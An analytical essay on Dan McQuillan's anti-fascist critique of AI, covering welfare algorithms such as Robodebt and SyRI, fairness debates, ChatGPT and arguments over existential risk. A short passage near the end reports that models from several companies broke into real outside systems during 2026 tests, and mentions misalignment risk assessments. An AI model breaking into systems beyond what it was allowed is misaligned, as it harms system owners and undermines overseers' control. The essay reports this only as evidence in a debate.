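# Dan McQuillan's anti-fascist critique of AI and of AI safety discourse

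## From particle physics to a critique of machine learning, 2014 to 2018

Dan McQuillan is Senior Lecturer in Critical AI at Goldsmiths, University of London, and wrote *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By AI he usually means machine learning, software that fits a mathematical function to past data and uses it to classify, predict or generate. He argues that this software sorts people in ways they cannot contest, and that governments short of money use it when they should be repairing services. He also thinks it suits authoritarian politics, whatever its makers intend. He does not think better data or ethics codes would fix these problems. He calls AI "a fake solution to real crises" in a March 2026 talk abstract, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*.

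He took a physics degree at Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Imperial College London, so he knows the mathematics behind machine learning. According to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, he then worked with people with learning disabilities, made websites with asylum seekers, held digital posts at Amnesty International and in the NHS (Britain's public health service), and worked on a citizen science project in Kosovo.

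### Fitting a line

McQuillan explains machine learning through a school exercise. Take some scattered points, each with a horizontal position $x$ and a height $y$, and look for the straight line $y = a + bx$ that runs closest to them. The method of least squares measures the vertical gap between each point and the line, squares the gaps and adds them up:

$$J(a,b) = \sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2$$

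The best line has the $a$ and $b$ that make $J$ smallest. It predicts $y$ for an $x$ that nobody has measured.

In *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* (2016), McQuillan builds on this. Each person or object becomes a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers for things such as pages visited, location and time of day. Hundreds or thousands of weights replace $a$ and $b$, and $J$ becomes the objective function (he says "cost function"), a score for how badly the predictions miss the known outcomes. The computer adjusts the weights many thousands of times, each time changing them slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. He compares this to a blind mountaineer feeling the way down into a crater.

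Sorting things into classes works in much the same way. His example in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* (2017) is a chart of tumours by the patient's age and the tumour's length, with green dots for benign and red for malignant. Logistic regression, a standard method, computes a weighted sum $z$ of the features and turns it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The usual boundary between the classes is the line where $z = 0$ and the probability is one half. A neural network stacks layers of such calculations and so develops its own features, which people often cannot translate back into reasons.

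McQuillan gets one detail wrong when he writes that the S-shaped probability function tends to "eliminate any ambiguous middle ground". When the features are weak predictors of the outcome, the fitted weights are small and most people get a probability near the average. The hard yes or no comes from a cut-off that somebody has to choose. That choice matters because much of his later argument is about who is responsible for what happens at the cut-off.

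### Science from below

In *The Countercultural Potential of Citizen Science* (2014), which contains little about machine learning, McQuillan asks whether volunteers who do research could challenge scientific authority as well as serve it. He observes that most projects are designed to be respectable, with volunteers collecting observations or sorting telescope images and professionals setting the questions. He prefers groups like Public Lab, where communities frame the question, build the instruments (such as a homemade spectrometer for detecting oil pollution) and interpret the readings. His historical model is Science for the People, which young American physicists founded after failing to get their professional society to oppose the Vietnam War.

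He then looks for weaknesses in the authority of science. A 2012 attempt to repeat landmark cancer studies reproduced only 11 per cent of the findings. Earlier, the physicist Ernst Mach had wanted to tie physical laws to the human practices that produced them. Max Planck insisted on knowledge independent of time and place, and his view won. McQuillan wants to reopen that debate using what the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari called nomadic science, which answers local questions without claiming a place in one total system. He was trying this out in Kosovo. According to DataShift, a citizen-data project, the work there began in June 2014, when young people from places near power stations and a ferronickel plant met in Prishtina to learn how to measure air quality.

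The cancer figure is awkward evidence for McQuillan because scientists found the failure by applying the ordinary standard of reproducibility. He also allows that the figure may be an outlier. Villagers complaining about a power station also need numbers that a ministry cannot dismiss, which gives them a reason to return to common instruments and standards. McQuillan partly accepts this. He wants nomadic science to exist alongside orthodox science without overthrowing it.

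### Force without law

In *Algorithmic States of Exception*, McQuillan (2015) turns from science to government. He starts with Edward Snowden's leaks about American and British mass surveillance, which he calls a diversion because advertising companies were already routinely gathering the same kind of data. Older databases forced designers to fix the categories in advance, but newer ones let these companies store whatever comes in and think of questions later. Data mining finds patterns in the stored data and uses them to make predictions about new people, and officials who have a prediction want to act before it comes true.

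An analysis gave Chicago's police a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a commander visited people on it to warn them. When the police were accused of discriminating against black residents, they cited the mathematics in their defense. McQuillan expected more programs like this, because the publisher Tim O'Reilly and others were urging governments to treat social problems the way Google treats spam, and budget cuts made that approach attractive.

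McQuillan describes this problem using the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a state of exception, in which a government suspends legal protection while officials still act with the force of law. Martial law is the classic example. A modern one is the camp at Guantánamo Bay, where the state has complete control over prisoners but places them outside its law. McQuillan argues that predictive systems spread small versions of this through ordinary life. Facebook's software shuts out users, who get no real explanation and can't appeal to anyone, and the lender Wonga uses thousands of data points to decide on a loan. He calls the result "continuous partial states of exception", and he thinks data protection law is useful as a tactic against it but futile as a strategy. Due process requires people to weigh inferences in the open, but the algorithm hides them. The exception also removes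 the distinction between public and private that privacy law depends on.

McQuillan's own cases suggest that whether acting on a correlation removes legal protection depends on the institution. He offers the American no-fly list as a good illustration, since people discover they are on it at the airport and then struggle to learn why. But a government office, the Terrorist Screening Center, compiles the list, and nothing in the paper shows an algorithm choosing the names. Official secrecy shuts people out. (One of his references is a report from the third day of a trial over one traveller's exclusion, so a court did hear about it.) Parole software does rely on correlation. University researchers used a dataset of 60,000 crimes to predict which people on parole or probation were most likely to kill or commit other crimes, and the predictions helped to set their level of supervision. Yet McQuillan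 grants that this software operates "within a legal context". In his third case, the American database behind drone strikes, no court would hear the target's side even if analysts picked every name by hand.

Correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the exception. Still, a parolee cannot rebut a reason that nobody can state, even at a hearing, and this narrower objection is a good one. The problem is serious with neural networks and much less so with a short list of weighted factors that a lawyer can read. A legislature could also forbid officials to act on any score they cannot explain. McQuillan's claim that prediction makes due process "a priori impossible" is too strong. Martin's later article, *Algorithmic sovereignty*, does locate the exception in the technical properties of machine learning, but it is about state security systems, where outside review is probably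 weakest anyway.

If law cannot help, McQuillan needs a form of resistance that does without it. He finds one in the critic Walter Benjamin's "pure means", action that neither founds a new legal order nor defends the old one, and he gives two historical examples. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit held that direct experience of God freed them from the rules of the Church. He likens them to Anonymous and its offshoot LulzSec, hackers who broke into security firms and published their data. In the English food riots of the eighteenth century, crowds seized grain, sold it at a price they thought fair and mostly gave the money to the owners. He compares the riots to cryptoparties, gatherings where people teach each other to encrypt their messages, which raises the cost of spying on them. One activist aimed to raise that cost from 13 cents per person per day to $10,000.

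Cryptoparties are the more convincing example, because people whose details appear in a hackers' data dump get no notice or appeal, which was also the complaint against Facebook.

### Paranoia and conviviality

In the 2016 paper, McQuillan also explains how prediction goes wrong at scale. SKYNET, an American intelligence programme, searched the phone records of 55 million people for al-Qaeda couriers. McQuillan reports that its analysts had seven known couriers, six to train the model and one to test it. At that scale, even a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand would flag 5,500 innocent people. He adds that the leaked slides do not show how directly the results contributed to drone targeting.

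He connects this with the political scientist James C. Scott's study of grand state schemes, such as Soviet collectivisation, that ended in disaster. Scott identified four elements: an official ordering of society, overconfidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to object. McQuillan sees all four in government by algorithm and adds a fifth, paranoia. He argues that machine learning treats coincidences as meaningful, and that its predictions change the world from which the next model learns. If police patrol where the software sends them, they record more crime there, which appears to confirm the software's predictions.

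That loop does occur where the data mainly measure police attention. But if the data measure the harm itself and the intervention works, recorded harm falls and the next model estimates a lower risk. Whether a system drifts towards paranoia therefore has to be established case by case, but McQuillan treats the drift as a general tendency.

McQuillan takes his alternative from the social critic Ivan Illich, who thought tools should be "convivial", meaning that they should enlarge people's autonomy and cooperation, not make them dependent. Illich counted schools and health services as tools too, and thought that any tool that grows past a certain point brings "regimentation, dependence, exploitation, and impotence". He argued that a society should therefore set limits on its tools and carry out what he called counterfoil research, to find early signs that a tool is becoming harmful and to help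 the people it would hurt recognise themselves as a group.

In 2016 McQuillan still thought machine learning might pass this test, to the extent that it helped people gain confidence in solving their own problems. He gave no example and left open whether the right tool was machine learning or perhaps the blockchain. He also described machine learning as needing vast amounts of data and producing reasoning that few people can follow, so it is hard to see how it meets Illich's standard.

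### A hidden mathematical order

In *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* (published online in 2017 and in a journal issue in 2018), McQuillan uses the history of science to explain why institutions trust these methods so readily. Platonists believed that a perfect world of forms lay behind the one we sense, and that mathematics gave access to it. Copernicus inherited this belief. His simple Sun-centred scheme predicted the planets less accurately than the old Earth-centred one, and he had to add complications to match it, but its symmetry convinced him. Galileo then used a new physics of motion to explain away the evidence of the senses, such as the absence of the great wind we would expect from a moving Earth. In McQuillan's account, modern science took from them a belief in a hidden mathematical order more real than experience.

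Data science, he continues, repeats the move. Its practitioners consider only what the data record, look for the function behind them, and give the result more authority than what the people concerned would say about themselves. Data science is "machinic" because officials act on the result directly. A social worker with a risk score for a family has little time to reflect, and McQuillan fears the spread of thoughtlessness, Hannah Arendt's term for carrying out instructions without questioning them or considering their consequences. Arendt developed the idea while writing about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann.

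A practitioner can plainly use the method without believing any of this, and McQuillan sees the difficulty. He concedes that data science claims no causal knowledge, but replies that people treat its output as superior "without actually having to make that claim". Yet he cites a face recognition tutorial whose writer admits to having "no idea" what the network's 128 numbers measure, and does not mind so long as two photographs of the same person give nearly the same numbers. Unlike Copernicus, who thought he had found the true shape of the heavens, the tutorial writer wants a tool that works. And a team that tests its model on cases it held back, and drops the model when it fails, is letting observation overrule the mathematics.

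Without the metaphysics, the paper's claim is that officials defer to a number because it looks like science. That may well be true, and the Chicago police fit it. But the paper has no evidence on how often officials follow a score and how often they override it. Its source for the social worker is a 2015 radio item titled "Government Halts Abuse Prediction Study", which is about a case where somebody in authority refused.

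McQuillan's remedy is still a reformed data science. He takes standpoint theory from the philosopher Sandra Harding, which starts research from the lives of people whom institutions serve badly, because they can spot assumptions that everyone else shares. He takes from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad the idea that measurement helps to produce what it measures, so the people measured should take part in it. His example is Graph Commons, a Turkish project whose users mapped the political and business ties behind the destruction of Gezi Park in Istanbul. He admits that this is only a parallel case, since it used network mapping, not machine learning, and "machine learning for the people" remained a hope.

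### The turn of 2018

McQuillan's tone is angrier in two short pieces from 2018. In the *Manifesto on Algorithmic Humanitarianism* he predicts that aid agencies will adopt machine learning because it promises a way to decide whom to save, and that it will define the needy in whatever way suits the agencies. He says that keeping an aid worker "in the loop" would not help, because the software has already shaped what the worker sees. He calls for "a rupture with current instantiations of machine learning" and for people's councils, directly democratic assemblies that were the subject of a separate paper he wrote that year.

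*Rethinking AI Through the Politics of 1968* adds a political argument. McQuillan argues that societies with plenty of data but little public money are turning to algorithms to ration what is left, just as racist authoritarianism is gaining ground. In his account, fascism promises national rebirth by dealing with the people it regards as contamination, and machine learning is good at picking out anomalies. But a bank's fraud filter also picks out anomalies, and McQuillan does not explain why the political use is more than one use among many. Only a year earlier, discussing Eichmann, he had written that he was "not concerned here with fascism per se".

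In Kosovo the problem had been who controlled the instruments, and the solution was to give them to teenagers who lived beside the power stations. By 2018 McQuillan saw values in computation "right down to the mathematics", and giving the same software to kinder owners would not remove them. He had not quite given up on computation, though, and he ends the 1968 essay by calling for a "fun yet anti-fascist AI". His best candidate is the hallucinated pictures of snail-dogs and trees made of eyes that engineers produced by running an image-recognition network on its own output.

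## The argument of "Resisting AI", 2019 to 2022

McQuillan outlined the argument of *Resisting AI* (2022) in *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, a 2019 talk at Goldsmiths. He argued that machine learning ranks people by correlation, and that institutions short of money use the ranking to decide who gets what is left. Their staff stop questioning results that nobody can explain. A politics that blames social problems on certain kinds of people can then use the systems it needs, which are already running. The book adds that some of the people excluded in this way will die.

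In the book's introduction, McQuillan writes that AI lends itself to "fascization", meaning solutions that move in the direction of fascism, though he is "not saying that AI is fascist". He takes his definition of fascism from the historian Roger Griffin, who describes it as a violent project of national rebirth in which the nation is an ethnic community and not a body of citizens. In McQuillan's account, fascism comes to power only when ordinary politics seems unable to solve a crisis and elites decide they need fascists to protect their position. AI would contribute by making certain responses to a crisis feel normal beforehand.

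### Ranking people

In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), McQuillan contrasts machine learning with ordinary statistics. A statistician wants to know how variables are related and how uncertain the estimates are. Machine learning only has to find a pattern that predicts well on new data, so a prediction about one person is really about people with similar recorded features. This may be good enough for an institution that deals with thousands of people at a distance, but it doesn't explain why people act as they do.

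His best example is NarxCare, which he describes in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an essay adapted from the book. American doctors and pharmacists use it to score a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Vets prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, and the system has counted those pills as the owner's. Hospitals and doctors have then refused painkillers to people with conditions such as endometriosis. The system has also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. Many states require doctors to consult databases like this one, and the system also analyses the doctors' own prescribing, so a doctor who disagrees with a score has a reason to keep quiet.

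McQuillan calls this arrangement an apparatus, a term he takes from Karen Barad. Barad starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's view that a quantum object has no definite properties apart from the experiment that measures them, and adds Michel Foucault's view that institutions help to make the kinds of people they administer. An apparatus draws boundaries that someone could have drawn elsewhere. The NarxCare score, the law that makes the doctor look at it and the pharmacist's refusal together give a patient high-risk status, rather than simply revealing it. That status could easily persist, since someone who can't get pain relief may try several doctors, which looks like drug-seeking.

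The quantum physics doesn't support this claim, because results about electrons aren't evidence about pharmacies. If "AI" means software plus the institutions and ideology around it, then the claim that AI deepens austerity is also partly true by definition wherever the institution is already committed to austerity. McQuillan accepts that ranking the likely failures of an engineering system seems unproblematic, and that the problems grow as the method gets closer to people. His argument is more plausible as one about institutions that use machine learning on people who depend on them.

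### Rationing and the undeserving

McQuillan had already argued in 2018 that governments short of money use algorithms to ration services, and he now traces this to the cuts that followed the 2008 financial crash. Ranking people by risk score also replaces a political question, how much a country should spend on its poor, with one that looks technical, who has the highest score.

A made-up example (not McQuillan's) shows the usual worry about such scores. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of them are committing fraud. A model catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent claimants and 4,950 honest ones, so about 15 per cent of the people it flags are committing fraud. This is still far better than the 1 per cent that picking names at random would find. Whether it is acceptable depends mostly on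 what happens to the 4,950 honest claimants. A call from an official asking for a payslip would take ten minutes of their time, but some would lose their homes if the office stopped their money until they proved their innocence.

McQuillan himself would object even if engineers cut the false alarms to one in a thousand, so that the model flagged only 99 honest people and about 90 per cent of its accusations were correct. In his view, the underlying problem is that the institution imposes "a single idea of what is for the best" and uses it to rank people as deserving or undeserving. He adds that the ranking hides common causes. If every claimant is struggling because rents have gone up, rent can't help the model tell claimants apart, so it drops out of the analysis.

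The last point is mathematically correct, and I think it is the best link he makes between the technique and its politics. But the limit doesn't apply to data analysis in general, since an analyst who cared about rents could compare cities where rents differ. The decision to ask which individuals are risky hides the common cause.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reviews some work that supports McQuillan here. Juan Carlos Perdomo showed that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to better predict who needs help most. Narayanan also describes how algorithms for allocating donated organs came to favour utilitarian aims over other values without much public debate, which fits McQuillan's complaint about a single idea of the best. But someone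 still has to decide who gets each donated kidney, and McQuillan's objection is much stronger against scores for suspicion than against rankings by need. He tends to conflate the two.

### Robodebt and the Dutch cases

Robodebt, an Australian scheme meant to recover overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and is probably the best-known case McQuillan uses. The Independent reports that more than 440,000 people were caught up in it, while the Australian Prime Minister's statement on the Royal Commission's final report gives more than 500,000 victims. According to The New Daily (2025), the government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion and collected at least A$751 million. RNZ (2025) reported that a second settlement in September 2025 brought the cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

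Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme spread a year's income evenly over the year. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns that person an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing and were entitled to help. The government then bills them for the supposed overpayment. In a preface that the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted, the head of the Royal Commission called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

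Robodebt did not use machine learning, and its error came from arithmetic that anyone with a payslip could check. McQuillan allows for this in the book's introduction, where he describes some of his case studies as "precursor algorithmic systems". In *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI* he also grants that many welfare algorithms are clumsy versions of rules that officials already had. Robodebt is strong evidence that a government looking for savings will automate accusations against poor people, and it would be odd to expect more restraint from the same government with better software. But it is not evidence that the technical character of machine learning causes the harm. If anything, it suggests that a government can do a great deal of damage without correlation or opacity.

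In the same essay, McQuillan discusses SyRI, a Dutch system that fits his account better. SyRI combined government databases to find people who resembled those behind earlier fraudulent claims. High water use, for example, might suggest that someone on a single person's benefit lived with a partner. The authorities used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

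The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was much larger. The tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes, and demanded that they repay the whole benefit. As Narayanan notes, the prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. It found that officials had kept data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people when they should have deleted it, and had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. Here a risk score did help to choose the victims. But the demand for full repayment is what ruined them, and it would have ruined any family picked. That demand came from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

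### Thoughtlessness and letting die

In *Non-Fascist AI* (2019), McQuillan says the danger is that people will behave more like machines, not that machines will rule us. He returns to Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness and calls it "a form of everyday fascist thinking", even in people who don't work for a far-right government. Neural networks produce outputs without reasons, so an official has nothing to argue with. He thinks requiring a human to approve each decision wouldn't help much, because that person answers to an institution with its own interests.

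The evidence is mixed. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in setting bail than judges in racially mixed urban areas, according to research that Narayanan cites. White defendants benefited more as a result. The disparity came from how judges used their discretion, not from mechanical obedience to the scores. In the Robodebt case, The Independent reports, the Royal Commission revealed that officials pressed on although they knew the scheme was unlawful. Thoughtlessness may describe the staff who sent the letters, but it understates their superiors' responsibility.

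McQuillan then turns to necropolitics, the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who is left to die. McQuillan uses it mostly to mean neglect, as when a state cuts housing or healthcare and then treats the people who suffer as the problem. Exclusions can accumulate because one system's judgement becomes another's data. He describes an Airbnb patent for software that rates guests for traits such as narcissism, partly by looking at whom they know, so a person could be penalised for a friend's bad score.

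McQuillan's evidence about actual deaths comes mainly from Britain. He cites an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity. During the first wave of Covid-19, guidelines classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as frail, so they would not get priority for ventilators, and some doctors issued blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people.

Machine learning made none of the decisions in these terrible cases. McQuillan himself reports that the hundreds of AI tools built to predict Covid infection or severe illness made no real difference. He presents the pandemic as a preview of what algorithms will do in later crises, so this step of his argument was a forecast in 2022. His nearest example of it already happening is NarxCare, and the harm he documents there is untreated pain.

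### Does AI lend itself to fascism?

In the 2019 talk, McQuillan connects machine learning with the far right because he sees both as ways of simplifying. He says that knowing things through AI means simplifying on the basis of "data innate to the analysis", and that right-wing populism reduces social problems to the exclusion of people with certain "innate characteristics".

This argument uses "innate" in two senses. Data can be internal to an analysis without describing anything people are born with, as with water consumption or a prescription for a dog. McQuillan's better version of the argument is that a score treats the effects of poverty as a fact about the person, so that being a bad risk starts to look like part of their nature. That seems close to how the far right talks about outsiders. The resemblance is strongest in face recognition, where software that assigns people a race treats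 race as something visible in a face.

But the idea of the undeserving poor is much older than fascism, and many non-fascist governments have based policies on it. McQuillan also mentions that IBM and its German subsidiary supplied the Nazis with punch-card machines. These machines could count and sort but couldn't learn from data, so this example shows what fascists can do with ordinary office equipment.

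Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, make a similar objection. They praise its explanations of machine learning but see a "disconnect" between the technical material and the politics, and they call the link between AI and fascism "tenuous". They think McQuillan rarely goes beyond the critique of bureaucracy that anti-fascists developed in the twentieth century. Steven George (2024) disagrees. In a review for the journal *PULSE*, he says the book has a "robust technical understanding" of AI. I mostly agree with Stürmer and Carrigan. The technical explanations are fine, but McQuillan gives no reason to think that another method of sorting people, such as income averaging, would have different political effects.

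McQuillan does not appear to have replied to them directly, but he had already accepted part of their description. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* (2023), he describes his approach as "a kind of radical continuity", in which AI is the latest form of a society that was already hierarchical. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who reviewed the book sympathetically, concludes that the real enemy is the older structures of power, not a new technology. If so, it is less clear why AI in particular needs an anti-fascist theory. McQuillan's best answer is probably scale, since a state can now apply finer distinctions to more people with fewer staff who might refuse. McKane Andrus and joice tang (2022) offer another answer in their review for the newsletter *Reboot*, arguing that AI is also a way of seeing the world that makes "us and them" thinking easier, whatever its developers believe.

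Because "lends itself to" describes a tendency, one harmless system can't refute the claim, and a far-right government's use of AI can't confirm it, since such a government will use whatever is available. Comparing similar places would give better evidence. The thesis would be weakened if cities that adopted risk scoring became no harsher towards migrants and claimants than cities that didn't, especially if this held through a recession. It would also be weakened if agencies routinely used the same methods to find people who are missing out on benefits, and continued when money was tight. It would be strengthened if systems built for one suspect group kept spreading to others, and spread faster than paper-based schemes had. McQuillan offers individual cases and historical parallels, which can make the thesis plausible but can't settle it.

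### Why he rejects repair

McQuillan briefly considers the usual remedies. He argues that removing bias from the data leaves the sorting in place. He thinks a more diverse workforce matters but won't transform the technology by itself. He sees most AI ethics as public relations that keeps people calm while the industry carries on. Fairness laws, he argues, assume everyone starts from an equal position, so they miss what he calls "perfectly legal injustices".

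McQuillan draws here on the biologist and philosopher Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge. Haraway argues that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and that people who claim a neutral view are hiding their own. A team that debiases a fraud model has already decided that fraud is the problem. A claimant might say the real problem is a form nobody can understand, but the team cannot learn this by adjusting the model. McQuillan therefore wants people's councils to question how the problem is defined before anyone builds anything.

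The mathematics of fairness lends some support to McQuillan's argument. In the earlier example, about 15 per cent of flagged people were fraudulent. Suppose that a second group of the same size has a fraud rate of 2 per cent, and that the model makes errors at the same rates. In this group it flags 1,800 fraudulent and 4,900 honest claimants, so about 27 per cent of the flagged people are fraudulent. The error rates are equal, but a flag is stronger evidence of fraud in the second group. Engineers can make a flag mean the same in both groups only by making the error rates unequal, and choosing between these standards is a political decision. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, set off a dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones, but it was fair by another standard,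 because a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

Narayanan agrees with much of this. He calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage", and describes a hiring tool that gave a candidate a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the video's background. An audit for racial bias could pass such a tool without anyone asking whether it works. But he wants to redesign the bureaucracies around the algorithms so that the people they judge get explanations and can appeal, and he gives examples of pressure for fairness bringing change. Amazon scrapped a tool that marked down women's CVs, and a British police force changed a system that flagged too many people from poorer areas. He also cites a simulation in which judges who followed an algorithm could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer defendants before trial without any rise in crime. McQuillan would say that small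 improvements like these put off deeper change. Narayanan observes that this is hard to test, and as far as I can tell nobody has shown it.

Amsterdam made a serious attempt to do what the reformers recommend, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on in 2025. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and left out nationality and gender. In tests, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so the team reweighted the training data until the gap had largely gone. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

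McQuillan could say that about a decade of fairness research had not produced a fair model even for a rich city that badly wanted one. An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project, and the city would have saved money by listening to them. A reformer could reply that the city measured the harm in a limited trial and stopped, which is how testing is supposed to work. I think both are right, but the reformer's point counts against McQuillan's claim that institutions can't correct themselves. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, had far clearer warnings and carried on for years.

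His dismissal of the law also looks too quick. Florencio Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in an otherwise admiring review, objects that activists can use European data protection law effectively. He points out that Meta kept its platform Threads out of the European Union largely because it feared litigation. McQuillan told Computer Weekly that he doesn't trust governments to restrain AI because he sees too much continuity between the liberal governments we have and the more fascistic ones he expects. That is a reason to worry about how courts will rule in future, but courts have already ended SyRI, and a finding by Australia's Federal Court brought down Robodebt.

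The record supports McQuillan on timing. Robodebt ran for four years before the court's finding, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld full repayment of childcare benefits until 2019. Both countries would have prevented much of the damage by requiring a person to check the evidence and hear the claimant before any agency stopped a payment or demanded money. This rule would have worked equally well whether the agency used a neural network or simple arithmetic.

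## ChatGPT and the dispute over existential risk, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after *Resisting AI* came out. In *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it* (2023), McQuillan calls it a "bullshit generator", and he means this as a technical description. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by guessing missing words in a huge body of text, and a guess is good if it matches the text, whether or not it is true. A sentence from ChatGPT that makes sense therefore shows only that the model guessed well. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (June 2023), he adds a social meaning, arguing that chatbots, like marketing and middle management, produce arguments that sound reasoned but have no connection to anyone's lived experience.

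Some philosophers have since defended the label "bullshit". The blog post *MUST READ* (2024) quotes an article in *Ethics and Information Technology* which applies it to the outputs because the programs cannot care about truth and their designers made them to produce text that looks true. But this describes only part of how companies now train the models. They also use mathematics problems with known answers and coding tasks with tests, where a plausible wrong answer gets no reward.

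McQuillan discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that uses people's judgements of sample answers to steer a model away from irrelevant or hateful ones. He argued that it can't change what the model learned from "the raw internet", and that users with a little ingenuity can still get hateful answers. The method also depended on workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour tagging obscene material.

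McQuillan thinks a better chatbot is more harmful because its remaining errors are harder to spot, but that doesn't follow. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and readers miss 6 of the errors. An improved version gets 5 wrong, and readers miss 4 because they have come to trust it. Each error is now more likely to be missed, but readers miss fewer errors overall. McQuillan is right only if readers become less careful faster than the errors decrease, which can happen.

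McQuillan asks why investors would pay billions for ChatGPT. He answers that employers don't need real intelligence, only something good enough to replace workers or, more importantly in his view, to make their jobs insecure. He therefore calls ChatGPT the latest round of a class war that began with the industrial revolution, and he mocks commentators who expected it to cut "staff workloads" rather than staff. His argument doesn't depend on the models being bad, since a chatbot that does the work well gives employers more power over workers than one that does it badly.

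### What the models can do

McQuillan makes several claims about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and he tends not to separate them. One is that the technology people fear isn't coming. In June 2023 he wrote that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, "isn't on the way to civilisation-threatening superintelligence", or AI far more capable than any human. He also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, was still far from attainable.

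McQuillan's evidence was thin. In the ChatGPT essay he said that the model's reasoning was a set of shallow shortcuts based on how often things appeared together in its training data, so that it was good at 24 × 18, for example, but poor at 23 × 18. He dropped the example from the version that appeared on his publisher's website four days later. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), an attack on the British government's AI strategy, he said that claims about agents (systems that reason, plan and act for themselves) already seemed "dated and discredited".

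Both statements are now out of date. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The frequency of phrases in old text can't explain this, since that text contained no proof. McQuillan's mistake was to infer what a model can do from the exercise that trains it, which is guessing the next word. Guessing the next line of a valid proof takes something that works like reasoning. He also wanted writers to stop mentioning AI's potential for good because the benefits were speculative, but in mathematics and software they no longer are.

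McQuillan could still deny that any of this is intelligence. He thinks that people who credit machines with cognition mistake the mind for a kind of computer, and a proof doesn't settle that question. But the case for existential risk doesn't depend on the answer, because a program that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if it understands nothing.

Superintelligence remains a forecast, so nothing in 2026 has refuted McQuillan's claim that deep learning won't lead to it, but he has lost most of his reason for being confident. Enthusiasts make bad forecasts too, as he often points out. In 2016, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said there was no need to train any more radiologists. In 2026 models from several companies, including Anthropic and Google, broke into real outside systems during tests. In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report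 and agreed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and had little confidence that the report could rule out misalignment. McQuillan was right in 2023 that catastrophe wasn't imminent. But if the risk is low because capabilities are limited, his habit of underrating them matters a good deal.

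In *Beyond AI*, a paper from September 2026, McQuillan still describes AI as "unable to deliver on its promises". That may be a fair description when the promise is better schools and hospitals, but it isn't for the promises about agents that he dismissed in 2025.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

In an interview that summer (McQuillan and Megson-Smith, 2023), McQuillan called the existential threat "a bullshit concern" that distracts from the real issues. These are two separate claims, since a well-founded concern can also distract from other issues.

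Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, although only the June study included all three questions.

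The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. A smaller rise in June was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

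One result does give McQuillan some support. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In June, with a sample 60 per cent larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

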